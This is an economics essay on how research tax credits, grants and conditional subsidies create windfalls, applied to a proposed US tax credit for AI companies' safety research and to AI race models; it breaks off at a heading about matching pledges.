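Suppose a company would spend $100 million a year on research without a tax credit and $105 million with a 10 per cent credit. A volume-based credit, which covers all research, costs the treasury $10.5 million, of which $10 million is windfall, and adds about 48 cents of research per dollar. An incremental credit, which covers only research above a baseline, costs $0.5 million if the baseline is exactly $100 million. It adds the same $5 million of research, or $10 per dollar.

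Suppose a company would have spent $100 million on research without a subsidy, and the government offers a 10% credit on spending above a baseline to get it to spend $5 million more. No tax authority knows what the company would have spent, so the baseline will usually be wrong. If the baseline is $80 million and the company spends the extra $5 million, the credit costs $2.5 million, of which $2 million is windfall. If the baseline is $120 million, the company gets nothing for the extra $5 million, so the credit gives it no reason to spend it.

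When the American research credit began in 1981, it paid 25 per cent of a company's research spending above a baseline, which was its average for the previous three years. This created the same ratchet that donors face when a match covers only increases. An extra dollar of research earned 25 cents at once, but it also raised the baseline, which cost the company 8.3 cents of credit in each of the next three years. At 5 per cent interest, the net incentive was 2.3 cents.

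The credit could leave a fast-growing company about 10 cents worse off for each extra dollar it spent on research. The law set the baseline at no less than half of current spending, so a company that had more than doubled its research earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar. If its growth then slowed, it still lost 8.3 cents in each of the next three years.

Tax data from the period fit this arithmetic. *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* cites the economist Rosanne Altshuler's estimate that the average incentive in 1981 was 1.3 per cent, or 2.3 per cent when giving more weight to companies that spent more on research. Companies that owed no tax had to carry the credit forward, which weakened the incentive further. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* reports that effective rates for 1981 to 1984 as a whole were less than a tenth of the official 25 per cent.

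The first studies of the credit found little or no effect on research, as one would expect from such a small incentive. But in *R&D Tax Policy During the Eighties*, Bronwyn Hall used the published accounts of manufacturing companies to estimate a short-run price elasticity of about one, and concluded that the credit added more research than it cost in lost tax. With that elasticity, a subsidy on all spending would add only about as much research as it cost. An incremental credit can do better because it pays only for spending above a baseline.

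### The American rules in 2026

In 1989 Congress replaced the rolling average with a baseline that depends on sales. Today's regular credit pays 20 per cent of research spending above this baseline. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the baseline is a fixed percentage of the company's average gross receipts over the previous four years. For older companies, the percentage is the share of receipts they spent on research between 1984 and 1988. Younger companies follow separate start-up rules. The baseline still can't fall below half of current research spending.

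This removes the ratchet, but a share of sales from the 1980s is a poor guide to what a company would spend now. Once a company's research spending exceeds twice its baseline, the minimum applies and the credit becomes a 10 per cent subsidy on all its research.

Companies can choose the alternative simplified credit instead. It pays 14 per cent of spending above half the average of the previous three years, so the baseline again rises with a company's past spending, but by half as much as under the earlier rolling baseline. The table assumes 5 per cent interest and a company that earns a credit every year.

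| Credit | An extra $1 earns now | It loses in each of the next three years | Incentive in today's money | Credit for a steady $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981: 25% above the three-year average | 25¢ | 8.3¢ | 2.3¢ | $0 |
| Regular credit, normal baseline | 20¢ | 0¢ | 20¢ | Depends on sales |
| Regular credit, minimum baseline | 10¢ | 0¢ | 10¢ | $10 million |
| Simplified credit | 14¢ | 2.3¢ | 7.6¢ | $7 million |

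The current credits are worth about a fifth less after tax, because a company must either reduce its deduction for research or accept a smaller credit.

The simplified credit gives a company that spends a steady $100 million a year on research $7 million a year for work it would have done anyway. If an AI company has averaged $100 million a year and now spends $400 million, it gets $49 million. Incremental credits rest on the assumption that growth in research spending shows the subsidy is working, but in a boom a company's spending grows without a subsidy.

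Congress extended the credit 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Federal Research Tax Credit*. Smaller credits cover energy research and basic research at universities. Companies can also deduct research costs from their taxable income. In 2022 they lost the right to deduct these costs immediately, but a 2025 law restored it for research done in the United States.

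### Israel's matching grants

Officials approve grants for particular projects. Suppose a project costs $2 million and the government pays half. If the company would not have gone ahead without the grant, each dollar of grant brings in another dollar of company money. If the company had planned the project anyway, it saves $1 million, and each dollar of grant replaces a dollar of its own money. When grant money is split equally between these two kinds of project, total research spending rises by the amount of the grants.

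In *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, Lach (2000) studied a scheme of this kind in Israel, using a survey of 180 to 190 manufacturing companies a year from 1990 to 1995. Most grants covered half of a project's approved budget. The law required officials to fund every eligible proposal, and they approved about 70 per cent of applications.

Lach estimated that an extra dollar of subsidy led companies to spend 41 cents more of their own money on research in the long run, so total research spending rose by $1.41. If every grant covered half of a project's cost and companies changed nothing else, this would mean about 30 per cent of the grant money went to projects they would have carried out anyway.

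Companies did change other things, though. Lach notes that a laboratory built for a subsidised project can make a second project worthwhile, and that a company short of engineers may have to close one project to staff another. A grant for a project that was going ahead anyway can also free up money for another that the company couldn't afford. The 41 cents is the net result of these effects, so the true windfall could be higher or lower than 30 per cent.

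The estimated effect of a subsidy can also depend on when it is measured. In one of Lach's comparisons, companies cut their own spending by about 30 per cent in the first year of a subsidy and made up for it in the second, so an evaluation after one year would have found only displacement.

The 41 cents comes from a working paper, and the published version is less encouraging. Lach (2002) found that small companies spent 11 shekels of their own money for each shekel of subsidy, while large companies seemed to cut back, though that result could be due to chance. Because most of the money went to large companies, the average was only 0.23 shekels, which is not statistically different from zero. The 11 shekels is hard to take literally, since the scheme called for companies to add only one. In the working paper, large companies added more per dollar than small ones. Because the two versions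 differ on which companies respond, neither is much help in deciding which to subsidise.

### Small and large grants in Ireland

Comparing companies that win grants with those that don't can easily mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. *The Effect of R&D Subsidies on Private R&D* (Görg and Strobl, 2005) begins by comparing Irish factories with and without research grants. Those with grants spent more of their own money on research, and those with the largest grants spent the most. But factories with big research programmes are also the ones that apply for big grants.

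Görg and Strobl paired factories that were about equally likely to get a grant of a given size, based on their exports, workforce, wages, age and other characteristics. They compared how much each factory's own research spending had changed since the year before. This removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, but not the effect of a good new idea that leads a factory both to apply for a grant and to spend more.

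| Size of grant | Change in Irish-owned factories' own research spending |
|---|---|
| Under €12,500 | About 30% higher |
| €12,500 to €55,000 | No clear change |
| Over €55,000 | About 18% lower |

Relative to the average grant in each group, companies spent very roughly €3 more of their own money per euro of small grant, and about 60 cents less per euro of large grant. Much of the large-grant money therefore paid for research that companies had already planned, though probably not all of it.

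One explanation is that officials who fear wasting public money choose projects that look sure to succeed, and companies tend to fund those themselves. The amounts are tiny by the standards of AI research. A grant of €55,000 would not pay one experienced AI researcher for a year, so a government can't use the Irish figures to judge when a grant to an AI company is too large.

Foreign-owned factories showed no clear response to grants of any size, although the study had only 144 observations of them. Görg and Strobl suspect that multinationals sometimes move research to Ireland from elsewhere, but could not test this. A government may be happy to attract research from abroad, but a funder who cares about the world's supply of safety research gains nothing when a laboratory moves a team from London to Dublin.

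### Who gets the money in Britain?

Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, used data on 43,650 British companies from 1998 to 2012. They weighted the unsubsidised companies so that the group resembled the subsidised one in the average, spread and skew of its characteristics. Subsidies increased research at small and young companies and at those that did relatively little research for their industry. But more than 85 per cent of the money went to large, old and research-intensive companies, where Ugur and Trushin found no additional research investment.

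Their explanation is that a successful company already does nearly as much research as it finds profitable. The company knows this and the government doesn't, so the company can collect the subsidy without doing more research. The leading AI companies are young, but they are large and research-intensive, so this explanation fits them fairly well.

Subsidies also added less to basic research than to applied research. A cautious company may find the return on basic research too uncertain even with a subsidy, yet the case for public money is strongest there. The same problem could affect safety work with no product in sight.

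Earlier reviews, which Ugur and Trushin summarise, are divided. In about 40 to 45 per cent of published estimates, subsidies had no effect on companies' own research or displaced it. Studies that better account for differences between subsidised and unsubsidised companies tend to find smaller effects. The larger effect on small companies is also disputed. Dimos and Pugh pooled 660 estimates and found weaker effects in studies of small companies.

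The strongest evidence that tax relief can work comes from Britain. In 2008 the government extended its more generous relief for small companies to many medium-sized ones by doubling the limit on assets to €86 million. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, John Van Reenen and colleagues compared companies whose assets had been just below the new limit the year before with those just above it. The two groups should be much alike, except that companies below the limit qualified more easily for the higher relief. In their 2016 version, research spending at companies just below the limit roughly doubled, and their patents rose by about 60 per cent. The price elasticity of research spending was about 2.6, well above the values near one that Hall found in America.

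This doesn't necessarily contradict Ugur and Trushin. The companies near the limit were medium-sized, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think many of them were short of cash, so the relief paid for projects they could not otherwise finance. A company that can raise billions from investors could finance such projects without the relief.

### When spending rises faster than research

A company can report more research without doing any more, by reclassifying costs such as a manager's salary, a software licence or routine testing. This is called relabelling, and it makes a subsidy look more effective than it is. The rise in British patents suggests that at least some of the extra research was real, because a company can't get a patent by reclassifying a cost.

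Zhao Chen and colleagues measured relabelling in China in a 2021 article, *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. A company there could cut its profit tax from 25 to 15 per cent if it qualified as a high-technology business, which required it to spend a minimum of 3 to 6 per cent of its sales on research, depending on its size. A company with sales of $1 billion, profits of $100 million and research spending of $29 million would be $1 million short of the 3 per cent threshold. Reporting another $1 million as research would save it $10 million in tax.

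Companies' reported research clustered just above the thresholds. Their other administrative costs fell at the same point, which suggests that they had moved some of these costs into the research category. Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24 per cent of reported research. The rest of the increase was real and made companies somewhat more productive.

A tax credit for safety research would be especially easy for AI companies to claim by relabelling other work. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions could plausibly book the time as either safety research or product development.

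Higher pay can also inflate research spending. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 safety researchers at $500,000 each, and a subsidy raises its budget from $50 million to $55 million. If it can't find anyone else to hire and competes with other laboratories to keep its staff, it may end up paying the same 100 people $550,000 each. It would then be spending 10 per cent more on the same research.

The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that a large share of research subsidies goes into higher pay for scientists, because most research spending is salaries and new scientists take years to train. Using American survey data on pay, he found that federal research spending raised the wages of scientists and engineers, particularly in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautics. Estimates that ignored these wage rises could overstate the effect of research subsidies by 30 to 50 per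 cent.

When a subsidy raises researchers' pay, employers who don't receive it have to pay more too, so they can afford fewer researchers. If a tax credit lets AI companies bid up salaries, universities and charities that do safety research will lose researchers. Higher pay should attract newcomers over time, so the problem is worst when a subsidy grows quickly in a field with few trained people.

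### Paying companies whose plans nobody can see

A funder could avoid most windfalls if it knew which projects would go ahead without help. *Government Subsidies as a Risk-Sharing Policy Tool in Innovation Investment* (Lu, De Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) sets out what the funder would need to know. For example, a project might cost $10 million and have an even chance of success. If it fails, the company loses the $10 million. If the company put the money elsewhere, it would earn $1 million. The project is worth doing if the company would gain at least $12 million from success, because half of that covers the expected loss of $5 million and the forgone $1 million.

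If success would bring $20 million, any grant is a windfall, unless the company can't raise the $10 million. If success would bring $11 million, the project would lose $0.5 million on average, and a grant of that size is enough to get it started. Lu and colleagues conclude that funders should look for such marginal projects, or for good projects at companies without cash. But every applicant has a reason to describe its project as marginal.

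Meunier and Ponssard (2018), in *Why conditional subsidies for risky innovative green projects should be prefered*, found a way for a funder to reduce windfalls without knowing which projects are marginal. In their model, the funder knows what a project costs and what it would earn if it succeeded, and can see afterwards whether it did. Only the company knows the chance of success. The funder makes every company the same offer and can't charge companies for taking part.

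Suppose a project costs $10 million and earns the company $15 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Without a subsidy, companies go ahead if the chance of success is above 67 per cent. The funder also wants projects with a 50 per cent chance to go ahead, and each of these needs an average subsidy of $2.5 million to break even. The funder could pay $2.5 million to every project, $5 million only to those that fail, or $5 million only to those that succeed.

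| Offer | Average payment, 50% chance of success | Average payment, 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million to every project | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $5 million if the project fails | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $5 million if the project succeeds | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |

Each of the three offers is just large enough to get the weaker project started. The stronger project would have gone ahead anyway, so whatever it receives is a windfall. Paying for failure costs the least because projects that need no help seldom fail. A prize for success pays the most to stronger projects because they are more likely to succeed.

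Meunier and Ponssard agree that a company rewarded for failure may not try very hard. If the funder knows each project's chances but can't see how hard the company works, it should pay only for success. If both the chances and the effort are hidden, the best offer depends on which problem is worse, and may include payments for both success and failure. Paying for failure suits cases where projects vary widely and extra effort makes little difference. It also requires an outcome that the company can't disguise, because if successes can pass as failures, the best offer moves back towards a flat grant.

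Governments can subsidise failed projects by lending money that a company repays only if the project succeeds. ADEME, the French environment agency, moved towards such repayable advances after flat grants in its clean-energy programme had produced some clear windfalls. European Union rules on state aid also favoured repayable advances. Where success was hard to judge, the agency set intermediate technical steps and asked for part of the money back along the way.

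In the model, a failed project is worthless to everyone, but in safety research, an experiment showing that a promising method doesn't work can save other laboratories years of effort. A funder would therefore do better to tie repayment to the company's earnings from the work than to the scientific result.

*Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty* (Besanko, Tong and Wu, 2017) assumes that the funder knows even less. In its model, a company is looking for a breakthrough that may be impossible. The longer it searches without success, the less it believes in the project, until it gives up. The funder doesn't know how hopeful the company is and can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. The funder can pay only while the research is under way, not for the outcome.

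Suppose a year of full effort costs a company $20 million. If the breakthrough is possible, finding it takes two years of full effort on average. It would be worth $100 million to the company and another $300 million to everyone else. The expected value of the search to the company is therefore $50 million a year multiplied by the probability it assigns to the breakthrough being possible. The company gives up when that probability falls to 40 per cent, because the expected value then only matches the $20 million annual cost. Counting everyone's benefit, the search is worth four times as much and should continue until the probability falls to 10 per cent.

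A subsidy that covers 75 per cent of the company's spending cuts its cost to $5 million a year, and the company then gives up at exactly 10 per cent. The right subsidy rate equals the share of the benefit that goes to others, whatever the company believed at the start. The funder can therefore set the rate without knowing the company's beliefs, but it has to know how the benefits are divided, which is hardly easier in safety research.

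A grant that requires the company to do a minimum amount of research works less well in this model. It keeps paying after the company has lost hope of succeeding. It also makes the company stop spending its own money sooner, because the government is paying for a slow search and the company would still collect the $100 million if that search succeeded.

These results assume that public money has no deadweight cost. When it does, no single rate is best for every company, since a company certain to succeed needs no subsidy. Besanko and colleagues then look for the subsidy with the least bad worst case. That subsidy always covers a share of what the company spends, because a company with no chance of success spends nothing and so receives nothing. With the $1.30 marginal cost of public funds used earlier, the highest share that passes their test in this example is about 70 per cent.

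This test guards against paying for hopeless research but not against windfalls, because a confident company would still get back 70 per cent of what it had planned to spend. Every lower rate, including zero, also passes, so the test can rule out some kinds of subsidy but can't be used to set the rate.

When several companies are searching for a breakthrough and each would benefit from a rival's success, they free ride on one another's research. Covering part of their costs doesn't solve this. Besanko and colleagues suggest letting the companies plan the research together, which would also allow a lower subsidy rate.

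Israel's grants combined the two approaches. The government covered half of a company's spending during the project, then collected royalties of 3 to 5 per cent of revenue if the product sold, up to the amount of the grant plus interest. A company whose product was certain to sell therefore received little more than a loan. By 1999 the royalties came to 41 per cent of the amount paid out in grants. For AI safety research, the hard part would be tracing the revenue. A study of a rare catastrophe would earn no revenue, so the company would rightly owe no royalties. But a method that made a chatbot more reliable would bring in money through millions of subscriptions, and the company could claim that customers had subscribed for other reasons.

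## How would a tax credit for AI companies' safety research work?

America's ordinary research credit makes no distinction between research that makes AI systems safer and research that makes them more powerful, so it gives companies no reason to shift money from one to the other. In March 2025 a technology advocacy group proposed a credit that would. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a company could claim 25 per cent of its spending on AI security research and "responsible development", on three conditions:

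1. It spends more on this research than it did the year before.
2. It publishes the findings, with redactions where security requires them.
3. It maintains a public safety policy that covers how it assesses risks, responds to incidents and keeps humans in charge.

Companies could claim the credit alongside existing research incentives. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run it. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give Congress a reason to check whether it had worked.

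The group's main example of the problem is OpenAI's disbanded team for controlling superhuman AI. In 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but the team received only 1 to 2 per cent, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026).

### What Congress has done instead

The group wanted Republicans to put the credit in the 2025 budget package (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025). Republicans left it out, and the package that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 instead included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. In *Tax Bill Preempting State AI Laws Passes House*, the group's MacKenzie described the ban as stripping away safeguards.

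No bill since then seems to have taken up the credit. The AI tax credits before Congress are mostly for training workers. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists a 50 per cent credit for cybersecurity training and a 30 per cent credit for AI training, the second capped at $2,500 per employee a year. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future*, a package of bills from July 2026, would take a tax break away from AI data centres for five years and spend the money on helping workers change jobs, but it has no credit for safety research.

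Some bills would pay for safety research in other ways. H.R. 6402 would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant programme for it, but LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows no action since the bill went to committee in December 2025. Another bill would offer prizes of at least $1 million for solving problems in AI, possibly including safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on the most advanced models. These bills would create a regulator to have models tested and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

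In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a credit for safety research with tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. A forum post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, instead suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50 per cent of a safety researcher's salary. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the extra deduction would save companies 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, less than half as much as a 25 per cent credit.

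### One example, four possible subsidies

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the group's proposal with a fictional AI developer, Matrix, which has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes 25 per cent of that spending, or $10 million.

The example leaves out what Matrix spent the year before. Suppose it spent $38 million and would have spent at least that much the following year, even without the credit. The treasury then pays $10 million for at most $2 million of new research, and at least $9.5 million of that payment is windfall.

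In the example, last year's spending only decides whether Matrix qualifies for the credit, which then covers all of this year's research spending. Haykel writes that the previous-year rule makes the credit reward new research instead of subsidising existing work, but for that to be true, the credit would have to cover only the $2 million increase, and would cost $0.5 million.

Haykel also calls the $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which would be a much smaller subsidy than a credit. A $10 million credit cuts the company's tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income saves only the tax on it, or $2.1 million at a rate of 21 per cent. The original proposal calls the incentive a tax credit, so the group probably means the larger sum, but anyone drafting a bill would have to specify which of the two it grants.

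| Subsidy to Matrix | Cost to the treasury | Cost per dollar of new research, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all $40 million | $10 million | $5.00 |
| Tax exemption for $10 million of income | $2.1 million | $1.05 |
| 25% credit on the $2 million increase | $0.5 million | $0.25 |
| Tax exemption for 25% of the increase | $0.105 million | $0.05 |

The last column assumes that Matrix added the whole $2 million because of the subsidy. That assumption becomes less plausible further down the table, where the company has less to gain.

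### The jump at last year's spending

If the credit covers all of Matrix's safety research spending, the company receives nothing if it spends exactly $38 million and $9.5 million if it spends one dollar more. Each additional dollar adds 25 cents to the credit.

The jump does discourage cuts. If Matrix had planned to cut its safety research to $30 million, it would gain by spending another $8 million, even on research it considered worthless, because the credit would then pay $9.5 million. The treasury would get 84 cents of extra research per dollar of credit, compared with 20 cents in the original example. The same incentive applies to any company that plans to spend at least three quarters of what it spent last year. But a company that is $1 million short can also reach the threshold by relabelling $1 million of product development as safety research.

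A company with no plans to cut its safety research can qualify for the credit with a token increase in spending. If Matrix raised its spending from $38 million by one dollar a year for ten years, it would collect about $95 million in credits and spend $55 more on research over the decade than if it had stayed at $38 million.

Paying only for the increase removes the jump but brings back the ratchet, because extra research this year reduces next year's credit. At 5 per cent interest, Matrix would gain only about 1.2 cents from an extra dollar of research. Matrix would probably have made most of the $2 million increase anyway, so the $0.5 million credit in the table is a worse bargain than it looks.

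Both versions also reward companies for bunching their spending in some years. The table compares ways to spend about $80 million every two years, once the spending pattern is established.

| Spending pattern | Two-year credit if it covers everything | Two-year credit if it covers only increases |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million every year | $0 | $0 |
| About $40 million, rising by $1 a year | $20 million | 50 cents |
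| $30 million, then $50 million | $12.5 million | $5 million |
| Nothing, then $80 million | $20 million | $20 million |

No laboratory could lay off its safety researchers every other year and hope to rehire them, but it could buy two years' worth of computing time or outside testing at once.

Congress could avoid the ratchet by fixing the baseline at what each company spent before anyone proposed the credit. Bunching would then help only companies whose spending fell below the baseline in the low year. But safety budgets can grow quickly. If Matrix's spending would have reached $100 million a year without the credit, a baseline of $38 million would give it a windfall of $15.5 million a year.

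### Which work counts as safety research?

Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight areas of qualifying research: alignment with human values, robustness and fail-safes, security against attacks, transparency, governance, data privacy, bias and fairness, and collaboration between humans and AI. The list is broad enough to cover much ordinary product work. For example, a company that makes its chatbot easier for office workers to use could call this research on human-AI collaboration.

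Deciding whether alignment work qualifies is the difficulty with the most money at stake. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* calls this an alignment technique and notes that the major laboratories use it to train their models. It also helps make a chatbot worth paying for. If Matrix had 200 engineers doing this work at $500,000 each, counting their pay would raise its qualifying spending from $40 million to $140 million and the full credit from $10 million to $35 million.

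The essay *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment research is likely to be key to staying competitive. If so, companies have good commercial reasons to do it, and more of any subsidy would be a windfall for research they would have done anyway.

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a research credit is that safety work is hard to tell apart from capability work. Many safety tests also track a model's general capability, so a company can score better on them without any special effort on safety. Arbel replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense, especially given the risk of bad publicity. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen also propose audits.

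Besides diversion, the credit could create windfalls, because a company can claim it for work it already does. The 200 engineers would carry on as before, and the company could honestly describe their work as alignment.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as testing against attacks and research on how models reach their decisions, and refine them as the field matures. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, points out that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge such claims and might need outside experts. Broad categories could also be hard to narrow later, because companies would lobby to keep any credit they were already claiming.

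A narrower definition could cover only work that would be useful to people other than the company's customers. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would qualify, as would methods for detecting a model that deceives its developers, but routine training that makes a chatbot more helpful would not. Work that benefits both customers and others would need a rule for dividing the cost, and any such rule will be somewhat arbitrary. But allowing the credit on only half the cost of a mixed project would at least halve the windfall.

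### Companies that make losses

An ordinary tax credit has no immediate value to a company that owes no tax. If a loss-making competitor did the same $40 million of research as Matrix, it would have to save its $10 million credit for a profitable year. At 5 per cent interest, the credit would be worth about $7.8 million in today's money if that year came five years later, and nothing if it never came.

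In a footnote, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for such companies. With a refundable credit, the treasury would send the competitor a cheque for $10 million. With a transferable one, the competitor could sell the credit to a profitable company. If the buyer paid 92 cents on the dollar, it would keep $0.8 million of the subsidy, even though it might do no safety research. A refund avoids this loss but makes the credit much like a grant given without first reviewing the project.

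The ordinary research credit also favours companies with revenue, as a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center points out. Haykel's version is for developers of the most advanced models, so universities and charities would be worse off than a loss-making company. They could benefit only indirectly, for example if companies' gifts to public research funds counted as qualifying research.

### Work that companies have already promised

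On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep the models from hacking into other systems.
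2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set a common auditor or testing method. But the companies now have a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors, and further dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

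Some of this work could qualify for the proposed credit, since the group's definition of governance research includes developing oversight frameworks and risk management practices. Suppose Matrix signed the accord, spent $3 million on an internal team and an auditor, and started no new research beyond what it had promised. Its total spending would rise from $38 million to $41 million. A credit on all of that spending would pay $10.25 million, while a credit on only the increase would pay $0.75 million.

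A subsidy for promised work is a windfall only if the company would have kept its promise anyway. OpenAI did not give its safety team the computing power it had promised, and Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which puts little pressure on companies to comply. A credit might persuade a company to keep an auditor it would otherwise have dropped after a year.

Excluding everything that companies have promised would also penalise those that signed. Matrix would lose the credit for its auditor, while a competitor that had refused to sign could claim it. A fairer rule would exclude only work that the law requires, and include the cost of the new teams and auditors in the baseline. The exclusion would cover more work if Congress passed any of the three bills on advanced models.

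The condition that companies publish a safety policy may not add much either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one when Haykel wrote. According to the news site ArcaMax, a draft law called the Great American AI Act would require one from every company that develops advanced models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Could a subsidy make the race more dangerous?

A company that receives a subsidy can also use it to compete harder. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this problem. In the model, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each company's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, so a company with twice the performance of its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster destroys the prize and harms everyone. In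 the main version of the model any company can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

Write *X*ₚ for the computing power a company spends on performance and *X*ₛ for what it spends on safety. Performance and safety are then

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*  and  *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*).

Here *s* is the odds that the company avoids a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results improve with more computing. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

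Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and cheaper computing leads a company to double both kinds of spending. Doubling both multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1. If *θ* is 1.5, they fall to about 7.6 to 1, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety research removes. The break-even point is *θ* = *α*/*β*, which is 1 here. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical companies choose their own spending, with cheaper computing making the race safer below it and more dangerous above it.

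These results are about subsidies for computing in general, which a company can use for safety or performance. In the model's equations, a subsidy for safety alone does better. With two identical companies in the main version, *α* and *β* at 0.5 and *θ* above zero, making only safety computing cheaper always reduces the risk of disaster. But it also leads both companies to spend more on performance, partly because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize. If companies can also claim the credit for product work, it partly subsidises performance, which brings back the danger above the threshold.

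Jensen and colleagues also consider a subsidy for only one company. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because the other companies can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. The result assumes that the favoured company cares about performance only as a way to win. A company that wants powerful AI for its own sake might keep pursuing performance at the expense of safety even without competition.

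With moderate subsidies, the right recipient depends on *θ* and on who can cause a disaster. If any company can cause one and *θ* is low, subsidising the company that is better at improving performance widens its lead, and its weaker competitor cuts corners to keep up, so it is safer to subsidise the weaker company. If *θ* is high, both companies already neglect safety, and it is safer to subsidise the stronger one, because this gives it enough of a lead to compete less hard. In Jensen and colleagues' illustration, subsidising neither company is best when *θ* is very high.

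A funder should subsidise the company that cares more about safety if the other company greatly underestimates how hard safety is to achieve and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the companies' views are closer, this subsidy can backfire. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried company. That company is then under less pressure to cut corners, while the more worried one keeps up most of its safety work even after falling behind.

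Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, but did not prove them in general. Nobody knows the value of *θ*, which may well differ between kinds of AI. The model is still a useful warning that a credit only profitable companies can use would in effect subsidize one side of the race. Congress would have chosen that side through its refund rules, without considering whether it was the safer one to help.

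### What the credit could achieve

Arbel compares a safety credit with the one in America's Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies had plenty of money, and the credit changed which projects they spent it on. Similarly, a safety credit can be small compared with an AI company's total budget, as long as it influences where a research director assigns the next team of engineers or batch of chips.

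Hundreds of orphan drugs have been approved since the Orphan Drug Act passed, but not all of this is due to the tax credit, because the act also gives companies seven years of exclusive sales. Eligibility is also easier to check for orphan drugs. Regulators can confirm that a disease is rare and that a drug treats it, but there is no agreed test for what counts as safety research.

A 25 per cent credit has the most effect on research that a company already finds nearly worthwhile. If a new testing method costs $4 million and is worth $3.2 million to the company, a $1 million credit lowers the cost to $3 million, which is enough for the company to go ahead. If the method is worth only $1 million to each of ten laboratories, as in the example at the beginning, none of them would develop it with the credit, because a company would need a subsidy of at least 75 per cent.

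The requirement to publish may be the best part of the proposal. Arbel notes that companies have a reason to keep safety advances secret when safety helps sell their products. Suppose Matrix spent $4 million developing a method that it would otherwise keep secret, and the credit pays it $1 million to publish. If nine other laboratories could then use the method and each gained $1 million, the public would get $9 million of benefit even though the credit had added no research. With a deadweight cost of 30 cents per dollar, the social cost of the $1 million credit would be about $300,000, plus whatever Matrix lost by helping its competitors.

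Matrix will publish only if it expects to lose less than $1 million by doing so. The requirement screens out some product work, because a company that earns a lot from a secret technique won't reveal it for a quarter of what the technique cost. It doesn't screen out papers the company would have published anyway, and it could still miss the most valuable secrets.

Redactions could weaken the requirement further. Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model give instructions for a weapon. But a company could claim the same danger to hide a commercially valuable method, and the Treasury would struggle to tell the difference. A reviewer with security clearance could read the full version and decide what the company may withhold. If other laboratories could learn nothing useful from the published version, the company should not get the credit.

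## How much do matching pledges add to donations for AI safety?

Private funders already match gifts to AI safety research, while a tax credit for it is still only a proposal. One of these funders is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. In 2025 the fund began making some of its money conditional on what other donors gave. Anthropic runs a much larger match on the shares its employees give to charity. How much either match adds depends largely on where the matching money would have gone otherwise.

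### How Tallinn's pledges work

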